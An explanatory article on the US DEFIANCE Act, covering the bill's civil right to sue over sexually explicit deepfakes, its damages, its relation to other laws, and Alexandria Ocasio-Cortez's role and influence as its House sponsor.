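# Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the DEFIANCE Act: her sponsorship of the deepfake bill and what it says about her political influence

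## Background: the bill, the congresswoman and the path through Congress

The Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits (DEFIANCE) Act is a US bill that would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made, shared or solicited it without consent. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, leads the bill in the House of Representatives with Laurel Lee, a Republican from Florida. Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina who died in July 2026, led it in the Senate. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that needs no recorded vote if no senator objects. The House has not voted on it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a web page that tracks members' positions, still listed the bill as waiting in the House on 2 December 2026.

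The bill has also become evidence in a debate about Ocasio-Cortez's political standing. In a January 2026 analysis for The Independent, *AOC’s bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*, the journalist Eric Garcia took its passage as a sign of her growing influence among House Democrats. DeFrank (2026), in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* for the news site TheWrap, reported that by late July she was saying the bill had frozen because her name was on it. Both claims could be true, since Garcia's is about her own party and hers is about a House that Republicans run.

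### Sexually explicit deepfakes

A sexually explicit deepfake is a realistic but fake image or video, made with AI or other software, that shows an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act. The bill's term is "intimate digital forgery", according to the House text reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 3562* (2025). Unlike a leaked private photograph, a deepfake can be made even if no real explicit image of the person ever existed. Paris Hilton, the businesswoman and television personality who campaigns for the bill, has experienced both. An ex-boyfriend leaked an explicit video of her when she was 19, and she says that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her are now online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

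Shultz (2026) points out in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, an audit of European politicians, that a generative model can make a deepfake from a single official portrait. The software is often a "nudifier", an app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Shultz also describes "gateway" pages, which look like a news feed about one politician, with a biography and ordinary photographs, but link directly to such an app. A visitor can then produce the fake locally in a few clicks. Because the gateway page need not contain anything explicit, the trade is hard to measure or to police with rules about removing content.

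In the same audit, Shultz checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. That is one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred, a gap of about 36 to one. Prominent politicians attract more of this material, but institutional prominence, age, migration background, political leaning and national law seem to explain very little of the gap. After Shultz adjusted for these factors, women were still 33 times likelier to be affected.

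A second audit shows how many different things "associated with" can mean. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, celebrity "leaks" or candid pictures of women in public life. They counted 50 members affected, including 46 women, or roughly one in six of the women in the chamber. Only eight of the 50, all women, had a fake image that could still be found on those sites. Gateway pages existed for 22 members. For 37, the search turned up indexed results with no findable content behind them, and in some of those cases a site may have used the politician's name only to draw search traffic. Members can fall into more than one of these groups. The counts exclude fakes that people made and kept to themselves.

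The list of websites also suggests why the targets are mostly women. There was a market for sexual or intrusive pictures of women, published without their consent, before image generators existed, and deepfakes can supply it without any access to the woman. The audit of the European Parliament may somewhat overstate the gap between women and men, because its search included sites devoted to pictures of women. But those sites presumably exist because the demand is for pictures of women.

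The figures cited for the United States are weaker. Hilton said at the Capitol in November 2026 that sexually explicit deepfakes had affected more than 50 million people, and cited research that found such deepfakes of 83 of the 156 women in the current Congress, according to Open Magazine's *‘Over 50 Million Impacted’* (2026). That would be more than half of the women, far above either European result. American politicians may attract more of this material, or the researchers may have counted more loosely. Without details of the research method, the figure is best treated as Hilton's claim.

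The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The DEFIANCE Act would add a civil right of action, so victims could sue for money or for an order to delete the images instead of depending on a prosecutor. How much such laws achieve is uncertain. Shultz found that politicians were no less exposed in European countries with deepfake-specific laws, and attributes this to weak enforcement rather than the policy itself. The comparison is crude because a website hosted abroad can reach readers in any country, whatever the law where the politician serves.

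### Ocasio-Cortez's arrival in Congress

Ocasio-Cortez, widely known as AOC, represents New York's 14th congressional district, in the Bronx and Queens. She had never held elected office when she beat Joe Crowley in the June 2018 Democratic primary, the election in which the party's voters pick their candidate. Crowley chaired the House Democratic Caucus, making him one of the party's most senior figures in the House, and his defeat was a surprise. The district is so Democratic that the primary usually decides who wins the seat. Ocasio-Cortez won the general election that November and took office in January 2019.

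She is a democratic socialist on the left of her party. She has often argued for cuts to the defence budget, which set her sharply against Graham, her eventual partner on the bill. Democrats had their own reasons to be wary, since she had just entered the House by defeating the chair of their caucus. Garcia writes of a caucus that "once shunned her" and of a legislature that dismissed her as a "firebrand", a member who could make headlines but faced real opposition from the Democratic leadership. The article is about how far she has come since then, so Garcia has some reason to emphasize her early difficulties, but she did start as an outsider.

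### How a bill gets through Congress

A bill normally becomes law when the House, with 435 seats, and the Senate, with 100, pass it in identical words and the president signs it. Supporters often introduce matching texts, called companion bills, in both chambers at once. The member who introduces a bill is its sponsor, and members who formally add their names in support are its cosponsors. In the current Congress, Ocasio-Cortez sponsors the DEFIANCE Act in the House as H.R. 3562, and Durbin sponsors it in the Senate as S. 1837.

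A new bill usually goes first to a committee, a smaller group of members who specialise in a subject, and most bills go no further. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides which bills it considers. H.R. 3562 went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced it, and in July 2026 it had not advanced, according to Fox News' *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images* (2026). The committee's chair is Jim Jordan, a Republican from Ohio.

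S. 1837 got further. On 13 January 2026, the Senate removed it from the Judiciary Committee and passed it, according to the list of actions in FastDemocracy's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. The House received it that day and held it "at the desk", meaning it has not sent the bill to a committee.

The House has two versions of essentially the same proposal, stalled at different stages. S. 1837, the bill at the desk, has fewer steps left because it would go straight to the president if the House passed it unchanged, while H.R. 3562 would still have to pass the Senate. S. 1837 doesn't need a committee's approval, only a place on the House's schedule, which the Speaker controls. The Speaker, currently Mike Johnson, a Republican from Louisiana, presides over the House and in practice leads its majority party.

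This may be why supporters have pointed to different people. In July, Ocasio-Cortez said Jordan was the person to ask about the House version. In November, the digital rights group Fight for the Future told supporters on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that only Johnson's decision about a floor vote stood in the way.

Neither man answers to the Democratic caucus, the group of all House Democrats, which chooses the party's House leaders and senior committee members. Good standing in the caucus can help a member get a better committee seat or the leadership's support, but it cannot get a bill to the floor while Republicans hold the majority. A member could therefore gain a great deal of influence among Democrats without her bill advancing.

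Members' positions on the bill are hard to determine from public statements. Among the 533 members now serving, Semblen found eight on record in support, five of them Republicans, and none against. The count of supporters is clearly too low, because Semblen classifies members only by their own words or news reports of them, and H.R. 3562 had twelve names on it the day it was introduced. The lack of declared opponents is more informative, though members who dislike a bill have little reason to say so while it isn't moving.

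Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law lapse when it ends. The current one, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters could then reintroduce the same text, but it would get a new number, and the Senate's approval in January 2026 would no longer count. The Senate also passed an earlier version in July 2024, which lapsed without passing the House. The membership of Congress will change too. Semblen lists 121 members-elect who are not yet in Congress, none with a recorded position on the bill.

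### Timeline, March 2024 to December 2026

- 6 March 2024: Ocasio-Cortez introduces the first House version, H.R. 7569, and the House refers it to the Judiciary Committee. ProPublica's *H.R.7569* lists eight cosponsors, four from each party.
- 12 June 2024: Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, criticises the Senate version, S. 3696, on the Senate floor as too broad.
- July 2024: The Senate passes S. 3696 without objection. The House does not vote on it.
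- 3 January 2025: The 118th Congress ends and both versions lapse.
- May 2025: The TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law.
- 21 May 2025: Ocasio-Cortez and Lee reintroduce the bill in the House, and Durbin and Graham in the Senate, where five more senators back it, as The Hill (2025) reported. The official text, U.S. Congress' *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images And Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2025* (2025), names eleven House cosponsors. H.R. 3562 goes to the House Judiciary Committee.
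- January 2026: Nonconsensual sexual images of women and underage girls spread on the social network X through Grok, its built-in AI tool. Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok.
- 13 January 2026: The Senate passes S. 1837 by unanimous consent. The House receives it and holds it at the desk.
- 22 January 2026: Ocasio-Cortez, Lee and Hilton call for a House vote at a press conference, which a press release, Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026), records.
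- 11 July 2026: Graham dies suddenly, on the Saturday before the interview in CBS News' *Rep. Mike Turner says he hopes Senate will pass Russia sanctions* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez afterwards credits him and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, with securing bipartisan support for the bill.
- Late July 2026: Ocasio-Cortez says that the bill is frozen because her name is on it.
- 17 November 2026: Hilton returns to the Capitol and joins Ocasio-Cortez and Lee in urging the House to vote.
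- 2 December 2026: S. 1837 is still at the desk, and the House has held no vote.

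## The right to sue that the bill would create

Since October 2022, a federal law has let people sue anyone who discloses a real intimate image of them without their consent. The version of S. 1837 that the Senate passed would extend that law to sexually explicit deepfakes, increase the money victims can win and give them ten years to sue.

### Who could sue, and for what

An image counts as an "intimate digital forgery" only if it shows an identifiable person, whom viewers might recognise by her face, a birthmark or a name posted alongside the image. It must also be sexual. The existing law, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, covers bare genitals and female nipples, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct, so a fake of a woman in her underwear would probably not qualify. Finally, someone must have used software or other technology to make the image,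 and a reasonable person viewing it as a whole must be unable to tell it from an authentic one, which excludes cartoons and crude collages.

Labelling a deepfake as fake would not be a defence, because the bill's findings state that labels do not reduce the harm. They describe a deepfake as a violation of the victim's privacy and a loss of control over her likeness, and both happen even if every viewer knows that the picture is false. A labelling defence would also let a deepfake site avoid liability by printing "AI parody" on every page.

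The victim could sue anyone who knowingly:

- disclosed the fake;
- made or possessed it with intent to disclose it;
- solicited and received it; or
- made it with no plan to disclose it, while knowing or recklessly disregarding that making it harmed the victim or was reasonably likely to.

"Disclose" includes transferring an image or making it accessible, so sending a fake in a single private message could create liability. Asking for a fake without getting one would not, nor would looking at one online. Someone who puts a classmate's photo through a nudifier app would probably be liable whether a court decided that the user made the image or solicited it from the app.

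In every case, the defendant must also have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the victim did not consent. Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022). A man who finds a video of an actress on a deepfake site and sends it to his friends could hardly claim he assumed she had consented. The victim would not have to prove that the defendant wanted to humiliate her. Even if she had consented to the making of the image, that would not establish that she consented to sharing it.

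A guardian, a relative or another suitable person could sue on behalf of a victim who is under 18, incapacitated or dead. The bill also keeps the 2022 law's exceptions for good-faith disclosures to the police, in court proceedings or for medical purposes, as well as for disclosures meant to help the victim and matters of public concern. Commercial pornography is also exempt, unless its makers used force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. It is less clear how that exemption would apply to a fake built on footage from a commercial film.

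### What a victim could win

Under the bill, a victim could recover one of two kinds of damages. The first is a fixed sum, called liquidated damages, that requires no proof of loss. It is $150,000, or $250,000 if the defendant acted in relation to an actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of the victim. The higher sum also applies if the deepfake directly caused someone else to do any of these things, for example if strangers who saw it began to stalk her. The second is the victim's actual loss plus any profit the defendant made from the conduct, provided no amount is counted twice.

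In a hypothetical case, a man makes a deepfake of a former colleague, Maria, and sells access to it. She can prove that it cost her $60,000 in lost pay and therapy, and he earned $20,000 from it.

| Measure | Calculation | Maria's damages |
|---|---|---|
| Actual damages | $60,000 + $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Fixed sum | Set by the bill | $150,000 |
| Fixed sum, with harassment | Set by the bill | $250,000 |

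Maria would get $70,000 more from the fixed sum in the ordinary case, and $170,000 more if she could show harassment. Actual damages, including the defendant's $20,000 profit, would exceed $150,000 only if she could prove a loss of more than $130,000. Most victims will probably also do better with the fixed sum, since it is hard to put a price on humiliation or on a job offer that never came.

Actual damages matter more against a business. A website that made $2 million from one woman's deepfakes could owe her all of it, and the bill makes the profit easier to prove. Maria would only have to show the man's gross revenue. If that was $26,000, he would have to prove that $6,000 went to expenses, or that some of the money came from unrelated images.

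On top of either measure, Maria could recover her legal costs, and the court could award punitive damages to punish the defendant. It could also order him to delete the fake. The 2022 law mentions only orders to stop displaying or disclosing an image, which would let him keep a copy.

A lawsuit can expose a victim again, because court filings are normally public and each side has to show the other its evidence. The bill would therefore let a judge allow a pseudonym, require the parties to redact or seal documents, and keep the images in the court's custody. Courts already allow some of these protections. In *Doe v. Constant*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, a woman suing as Jane Doe asked for an early order under the 2022 law, and the court found that she could probably show that the photographs of her met the law's definition.

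Victims would have ten years to sue, starting when they reasonably discover the violation or when they turn 18, whichever is later. A 15-year-old who finds a deepfake of herself could sue until she is 28. If someone posted a deepfake of a woman in 2027 and she discovered it in 2030, she would have until 2040.

### If the defendant is anonymous or has no money

All of this depends on the victim being able to name a defendant who can pay. The bill's findings state that victims may be unable to determine who made an image, but the bill gives them no new way to find out. A victim can usually sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website or internet provider to hand over account records. That costs money, and it may not identify the maker if he or she used a throwaway account or a host abroad. The ten-year period for filing suit would help, but it runs from when the victim discovers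 the violation, so it could expire before she learns who was responsible.

If Maria does identify the man but everything he owns is worth $10,000, she could win $150,000 and collect very little of it. The difference between the two measures would no longer matter, and she would have the same trouble recovering her legal fees. A lawyer who expects to be paid out of the winnings might not take her case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sharing of Intimate Images Without Consent*, a guide to the 2022 law, tells victims that the government cannot assist or represent them in this private lawsuit.

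An order to delete the image would still help, since even a defendant with no money can obey it. But it would bind only the defendant, and other people might have copies. The right to sue would therefore be most useful against a former partner, a colleague or a US business, and least useful against an anonymous stranger overseas.

### How it differs from a ban and from existing law

Under the bill, a person who makes a fake faces consequences only if the victim sues. The bill creates no crime and no regulator, so it is not a ban in the ordinary sense of the word, though The Independent's headline called it a bill "to ban deepfake AI porn". The threat of a $150,000 judgment may deter people, but only if they expect someone to identify them and take them to court.

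The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is closer to a ban, because it makes publishing such images a crime. It also punishes threats to publish them.

| | DEFIANCE Act (bill) | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Right to sue (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Would add deepfakes to the 2022 law | Real images and deepfakes | Real images; deepfakes unsettled |
| Conduct | Making, disclosing, possessing with intent to disclose, soliciting and receiving | Publishing online, or threatening to | Disclosing |
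| Who brings the case | The victim | Federal prosecutors; the Federal Trade Commission against platforms | The victim |
| Main consequences | $150,000 or $250,000, or actual damages with profits; deletion orders | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; removal within 48 hours | $150,000 or actual damages; orders to stop sharing |

A prosecutor under the TAKE IT DOWN Act has more to prove than a victim suing under the DEFIANCE Act would. If the person shown is an adult, the government must prove that the defendant intended to cause harm or did cause it, and must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. A civil plaintiff normally needs to show only that her account is more likely true than not. The crime also covers less conduct than the civil claim would. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the law does not define "publish",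 and a court could conclude that sending an image to one person is not publishing it. Making a deepfake and keeping it is not an offence under that law.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a court must order a convicted offender to pay the victim restitution, but only if a prosecutor takes the case and wins. The Act doesn't give victims a right to sue, as the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen pointed out in a statement to a Senate subcommittee. The group also said that two-thirds of states have bans on AI-generated deepfake pornography that include a right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act would leave those state laws in place, so it would add the most in the remaining third. In the other states, it would let victims sue in federal court and, in some, probably recover more money.

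The bill amends the 2022 law, which is the law it is most easily confused with. Encode (2024), an AI policy group, described the change in a coalition letter as "clarifying" the existing right. That description is fair on the basic question of whether deepfake victims can sue, which the 2022 law leaves open. The law defines an intimate image as one that shows an identifiable person's body, and it is unclear whether a court would accept that a fake does.

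The TAKE IT DOWN Act may have made it harder to tell whether victims of deepfakes can sue under the 2022 law. Its criminal provisions refer separately to "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could infer that Congress regards these as different things and, by leaving the 2022 law unchanged, meant to limit its right to sue to victims of real images. But the Act also defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which supports the opposite reading. The DEFIANCE Act would settle the question, and it would go beyond clarifying the law by adding liability for making or soliciting an image, the $250,000 sum and a claim to the defendant's profits.

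### What stays the same for platforms

The bill would not require platforms to remove anything. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has required removal since May 2026, along with reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

The bill also doesn't change Section 230, a provision of the Communications Act that generally prevents courts from holding an online service liable for content that someone else provided. Section 230 has an exception for federal crimes but no similar one for civil claims. The 2022 law doesn't mention Section 230 either, and the Congressional Research Service thought that courts would probably apply both laws together. Victims could then sue people who had created or helped develop an image, but not a platform that only hosted it. The Service considered it less likely that a court would decide that the 2022 law overrides Section 230.

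Section 230 protects users as well as companies, so someone who reposts a stranger's deepfake might argue that another person provided the content. If courts agreed, the right to sue over disclosure would be much weaker, and victims would mostly be left with claims against the makers. Deepfake victims would at least have a maker to sue, whereas many leaked photographs are selfies that the victims took themselves.

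Unlike an ordinary host, a company whose own AI tool generates the image may be partly responsible for creating it, in which case Section 230 would not protect the company. But the victim would still have to prove that the company knowingly produced the fake, and knew or recklessly disregarded that she had not consented. It is hard to predict how a court would apply these requirements to software that makes images automatically for millions of users.

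Axios (2024) reported that the bill would hold perpetrators accountable, but that some advocates wanted a more targeted way to hold platforms accountable. They have a point, because a platform is easy to identify and can usually pay, while the person who made the deepfake may be impossible to identify and unable to pay.

Several policy groups, however, see the focus on perpetrators as a reason to support the bill. If a platform faces penalties for leaving an image up but none for taking it down, its safest course is to remove anything doubtful, including lawful material. Fight for the Future (2024) contrasted the DEFIANCE Act with SESTA/FOSTA, a 2018 law that narrowed Section 230 to fight sex trafficking. The group blames that law for censorship that did more harm than good. Critics have a similar worry about the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on a technology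 law blog, warned that the act's removal system could reach more than the images it targets and would cause trouble for any service that hosts users' posts.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, takes much the same view. In its statement on the Senate vote, *The DEFIANCE Act Shows How to Govern AI Without Overreach*, ITIF (2026) argues, in Semblen's summary, that the bill targets the people who make and spread the images instead of the platforms, and so would not discourage lawful speech. Technology companies have an obvious interest in a bill that puts no duties on them, and their trade association, in SIIA (2024), named the bill as one of the "viable vehicles" for dealing with the problem. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it makes industry support weak evidence of how well the bill would work for victims.

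The case for leaving platforms out is stronger now than it was in 2024, because victims can now use the TAKE IT DOWN Act to get an image removed. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected that even platforms acting in good faith could face many lawsuits. Courts would probably dismiss most of those suits early under Section 230, but a small platform would still have to pay a lawyer to get them dismissed.

### Free speech and breadth

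The First Amendment protects much sexual material, and a law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free-speech law. Under this test, which few laws pass, the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive way of serving it.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in a letter to Durbin and Graham that the DEFIANCE Act would survive a First Amendment challenge. CDT (2024) accepted that many of these images are not legally obscene and so have constitutional protection. But it considered the harm to victims compelling and the bill narrow, since a defendant must act knowingly and be at least reckless about consent. It cited *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that held recklessness was a sufficient standard in a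 case about threats. It also argued that deepfakes themselves suppress speech by driving the women they depict out of public discussion.

State court rulings offer some support for the bill's constitutionality. By May 2025, the highest courts of six states had upheld laws against sharing real intimate images, most of them under strict scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those courts gave weight to features that the DEFIANCE Act shares, such as a required state of mind and an exception for matters of public concern. But a leaked photograph reveals something true and private, and several of the state laws applied only where the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Because a deepfake reveals nothing true about its subject, courts would have to accept that losing control over one's own sexual image is a comparable harm. I think they probably would, but no state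 decision about real photographs settles the question.

Satire is a harder case. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, an article for *Reason* magazine, objected that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's similar definition would cover Photoshopping a celebrity's head onto someone else's racy picture. The DEFIANCE Act goes further in one respect, because a victim suing over disclosure would not have to prove harm. An artist also could not escape liability by labeling a realistic sexual image of a politician as satire. The reply is that the exception for matters of public concern would protect genuine political commentary, and that a satirist can avoid the problem by making the image look unreal. How much the exception protects would depend on the judge.

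The claim against people who make a deepfake and show it to nobody seems to me the part of the bill most vulnerable to a court challenge. CDT's letter described the 2024 version as covering production "with intent to disclose", so its defence of that version doesn't directly address images made with no intent to share them. To be liable, the maker must know, or recklessly disregard, that making the image harmed the victim or was likely to. But the bill doesn't explain how an image that stays on one person's computer causes harm. A court might accept the violation itself as harm, or it might require something more, such as the victim's distress at finding out. If a court struck this claim down, the severability clause would keep the rest of the bill in force.

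The damages could also be disproportionate when the defendant is a minor. A 15-year-old who makes a deepfake of a classmate and sends it to one friend could face the same $150,000 claim as an adult who sells such images, because the bill doesn't distinguish between defendants by age. Supporters can answer that the 2022 law already sets that sum for real images, and that the classmate may suffer just as much whoever made the fake. That is a reasonable argument about compensation, but it does little to show that the sum is proportionate to what the teenager did, and teenagers are among the defendants least able to pay.

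## What Ocasio-Cortez did as the bill's House sponsor

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the DEFIANCE Act in the House in March 2024 and again in May 2025. Durbin had introduced the same text in the Senate five weeks before her first version. Her main contributions were building support for the bill in the House and campaigning for it as someone who had found a sexually explicit deepfake of herself.

### What a sponsor does

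A House bill can have only one sponsor, the representative who introduces it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills* (2025). If several members submit a bill together, the one named first is the sponsor and the rest are cosponsors. Introducing a bill takes little effort. The sponsor signs it and puts it in the "hopper", a wooden box on the House floor, or her office emails it to the clerk.

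A member of Congress can sponsor a bill without writing any of it. Each chamber has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into statutory language, and almost every member uses it. The proposals can come from anyone, including advocacy groups and members of the other chamber.

Introducing a bill also gives the sponsor no power to get it passed. She can recruit cosponsors, negotiate changes and press the leadership for a vote, but she doesn't have to, and many sponsors do very little. A House sponsor has no formal role in the Senate, where only senators can introduce, amend or vote on bills. Sponsorship alone is therefore weak evidence of influence, and the work a member does to advance the bill matters more.

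### Who wrote the 2024 bill

Sen. Dick Durbin introduced S. 3696 on 30 January 2024 with Graham, Hawley and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. The Congressional Record (2024), the official transcript of Congress, contains the bill's full text. His office's summary, *DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, cited the AI-generated explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift that had spread across social media that month.

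Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 7569 on 6 March. Its text, in U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), matches Durbin's word for word, apart from trivial differences in the sentence that names the bill.

A draft of the Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, also suggests that the text came from the Senate. It names Durbin, Graham and Hawley but not Klobuchar, so it probably dates from before she joined them. It also bears "S.L.C.", the mark of the Senate's legislative counsel, so Senate lawyers almost certainly put the bill into legal form. Ocasio-Cortez's office could have contributed ideas before January, but nothing in the draft or the two bills suggests that it did.

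The Sexual Violence Prevention Association (SVPA), a nonprofit founded by Omny Miranda Martone, claims a large part in drafting the bill. Its campaign page, *Tell Congress to pass The DEFIANCE Act*, says the group worked with victims and Congress on the draft. A later SVPA press release, *Survivors urge the House to Pass the DEFIANCE Act at Advocacy Day* (2026), calls the bill "authored by the SVPA" in collaboration with members of Congress and survivors.

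Other accounts give the SVPA a real but smaller role. At the January 2026 press conference, Ocasio-Cortez called Martone "essential in crafting and advocating for this legislation", according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Durbin told the Senate in 2024 that survivor advocates had shaped the bill, but he did not name the SVPA as its author. *Omny Miranda Martone*, a profile by The 19th, a news outlet that covers gender and politics, says only that Martone worked with Ocasio-Cortez to "push for" it. These accounts are consistent if the SVPA and survivors helped decide what the bill should do and Senate lawyers wrote the provisions. "Authored" is probably too strong, and the SVPA has an obvious interest in claiming credit.

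Ocasio-Cortez's office slightly overstated her part. The day after she introduced H.R. 7569, it put out a release titled *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (2024), although the Senate version had been introduced in January. In the release, she more accurately said she was grateful to lead the legislation with Durbin, and he thanked her for introducing it in the House.

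Ocasio-Cortez clearly found Republicans willing to cosponsor the bill. H.R. 7569 began with four cosponsors from each party and had seven from each when the Congress ended, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The even split was probably deliberate, since a bill from one of the best-known members of the Democratic left could easily have looked partisan. Lee was among the six members who joined later, and in 2025 she became the bill's Republican co-lead.

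### Her own experience of a deepfake

In April 2024, the month after she introduced the bill, *Rolling Stone* published an interview in which Ocasio-Cortez described finding a deepfake of herself. She was scrolling through X during a meeting when she saw an image that showed her performing a sexual act, according to Mediaite's *AOC Sounds Alarm Over Deepfakes After She's Targeted with AI Porn*. Her first thought, later quoted in Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026), was "I need to get this off my screen".

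She connected the image directly with having survived a physical sexual assault, saying that seeing it "resurfaces trauma". She also argued that people make deepfakes with the same intention that lies behind rape, which she described as "power, domination, and humiliation", and warned that some victims would kill themselves.

Ocasio-Cortez first said publicly that she was a survivor of sexual assault in February 2021, during an Instagram broadcast about the attack on the Capitol the previous month. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Networked Harassment* reports that critics on social media began to question her story almost immediately. So she did not first disclose the assault to promote the bill, and she had good reason to expect more abuse if she talked about it again.

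Her comparison with rape concerns motive and probably doesn't fit every case. Some people make deepfakes for money or sexual gratification and may barely think about the woman they depict. The bill doesn't depend on the comparison, since a victim would not have to prove that the defendant meant to humiliate her. Her account of how a deepfake affected her is more useful to the case for the bill. She knew the image was false, and it still brought back a real assault. Her experience suggests that a fake can do serious harm even when people know it is fake, which supports the provision that labelling a deepfake as fake is no defence.

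Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced H.R. 7569 when the interview appeared, and Durbin's version was even older, though Mediaite presented the legislation as something she was planning after the deepfake. Her experience with the deepfake may explain why she took up the bill or campaigned for it so persistently, but it can't explain where the text came from.

The interview changed her standing as an advocate. A sponsor normally describes harm that other people have suffered, and opponents can suggest that she is exaggerating or has misunderstood it. Ocasio-Cortez could now speak from her own experience. In January 2026 she described the bill's supporters as a coalition of survivors as well as legislators, and she appeared with Hilton and Francesca Mani, a young survivor who campaigns with her mother. Someone had also made explicit deepfakes of Martone during the campaign for laws against them.

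Her account also reached people who would not usually look to her for leadership. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, quoted her comparison with sexual assault in *Victory! Senate Passes DEFIANCE Act to Combat Sexual Deepfakes*.

As a member of Congress, Ocasio-Cortez is an unusual victim because she has a staff, a large audience and easy access to lawyers, which a typical teenager lacks. Her experience is good evidence that deepfakes cause harm, but we can learn much less from it about whether a lawsuit is the right remedy. The DEFIANCE Act might not have helped even her if the person who posted the image used an untraceable account.

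### How Durbin used her account in the Senate

On 12 June 2024, Durbin, then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the Senate to pass the bill. His speech, in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), drew heavily on the interview. He told senators that Ocasio-Cortez was a victim, and quoted her on the shock of seeing images "that someone could think are real". He also repeated her description of deepfakes as a way of "digitizing violent humiliation".

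He then turned to a high school in McHenry County, Illinois, where at least 22 students had found out in March of that year that deepfakes of them were circulating. One was an altered photograph of two girls at their prom. His earlier example, Ocasio-Cortez, was a colleague every senator could picture, and the students' case showed that a victim need not be famous.

Cynthia Lummis's objection was enough to stop the bill that day. She agreed with Durbin about the harm but argued that the definitions were too broad and that platforms could be liable for images they hosted unknowingly. Durbin replied that the bill put no liability on platforms and that a defendant had to know, or recklessly disregard, that the victim had not consented. Ocasio-Cortez's experience couldn't help him answer Lummis, because they disagreed about the bill's drafting.

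Durbin used her words again on 13 January 2026, when he asked the Senate to pass S. 1837. According to the Congressional Record (2026), he thanked her for her "leadership" and "bravery". He also called her "a person I don't know well on a personal basis", but said he had seen her work. They presumably worked together mostly through their staffs and a shared text, as is common for members of different chambers.

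In the same speech, Durbin said that her measure had "passed the House of Representatives", but the House has never voted on either of her bills. His office's press release, *Durbin Successfully Passes Bill To Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfake Images*, leaves out both that error and his remark about not knowing her well.

### What changed between the 2024 and 2025 texts

Ocasio-Cortez told a reporter in January 2026 that the sponsors had addressed the concerns about the 2024 legislation to "sufficiency", according to the Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC* (2026). When the reporter asked about resistance from technology companies, she said they were "OK on that front". She didn't say which concerns the sponsors had addressed, but the bill texts show what they changed.

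They revised the bill twice. In July 2024 the Senate adopted a substitute text, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2024). In May 2025 both chambers received a second revision, which appears in the official text of S. 1837 as Durbin introduced it.

| Provision | Ocasio-Cortez's bill, March 2024 | Senate text, July 2024 | Both bills, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a fake | Made with software and looks authentic | Essentially the same | Must also be false in some respect |
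| Making a fake with no plan to share it | Liability if the maker knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the lack of consent | Maker must also know of, or recklessly disregard, actual or likely harm | Same as July 2024 |
| Soliciting a fake | Asking is enough | Asking is enough | Must ask and receive |
| Fixed damages | $150,000 | $150,000 or $250,000 | Same as July 2024 |
| Defendant's profits and punitive damages | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
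| Orders to delete the image | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
| Intellectual property law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left unchanged |

The revisions made fewer people liable but raised the amount a liable person could owe. The clearest narrowing is in the definition of "digital forgery". Under the 2024 wording, if a woman took a real nude photograph of herself and someone brightened it with an editing app, the result was arguably a digital forgery, because software had altered an authentic image and the result looked authentic. The 2025 version requires the image to falsely represent either the person or whatever makes it intimate, so the brightened photograph would no longer count. If someone shared it without her consent, she could still sue under the 2022 law.

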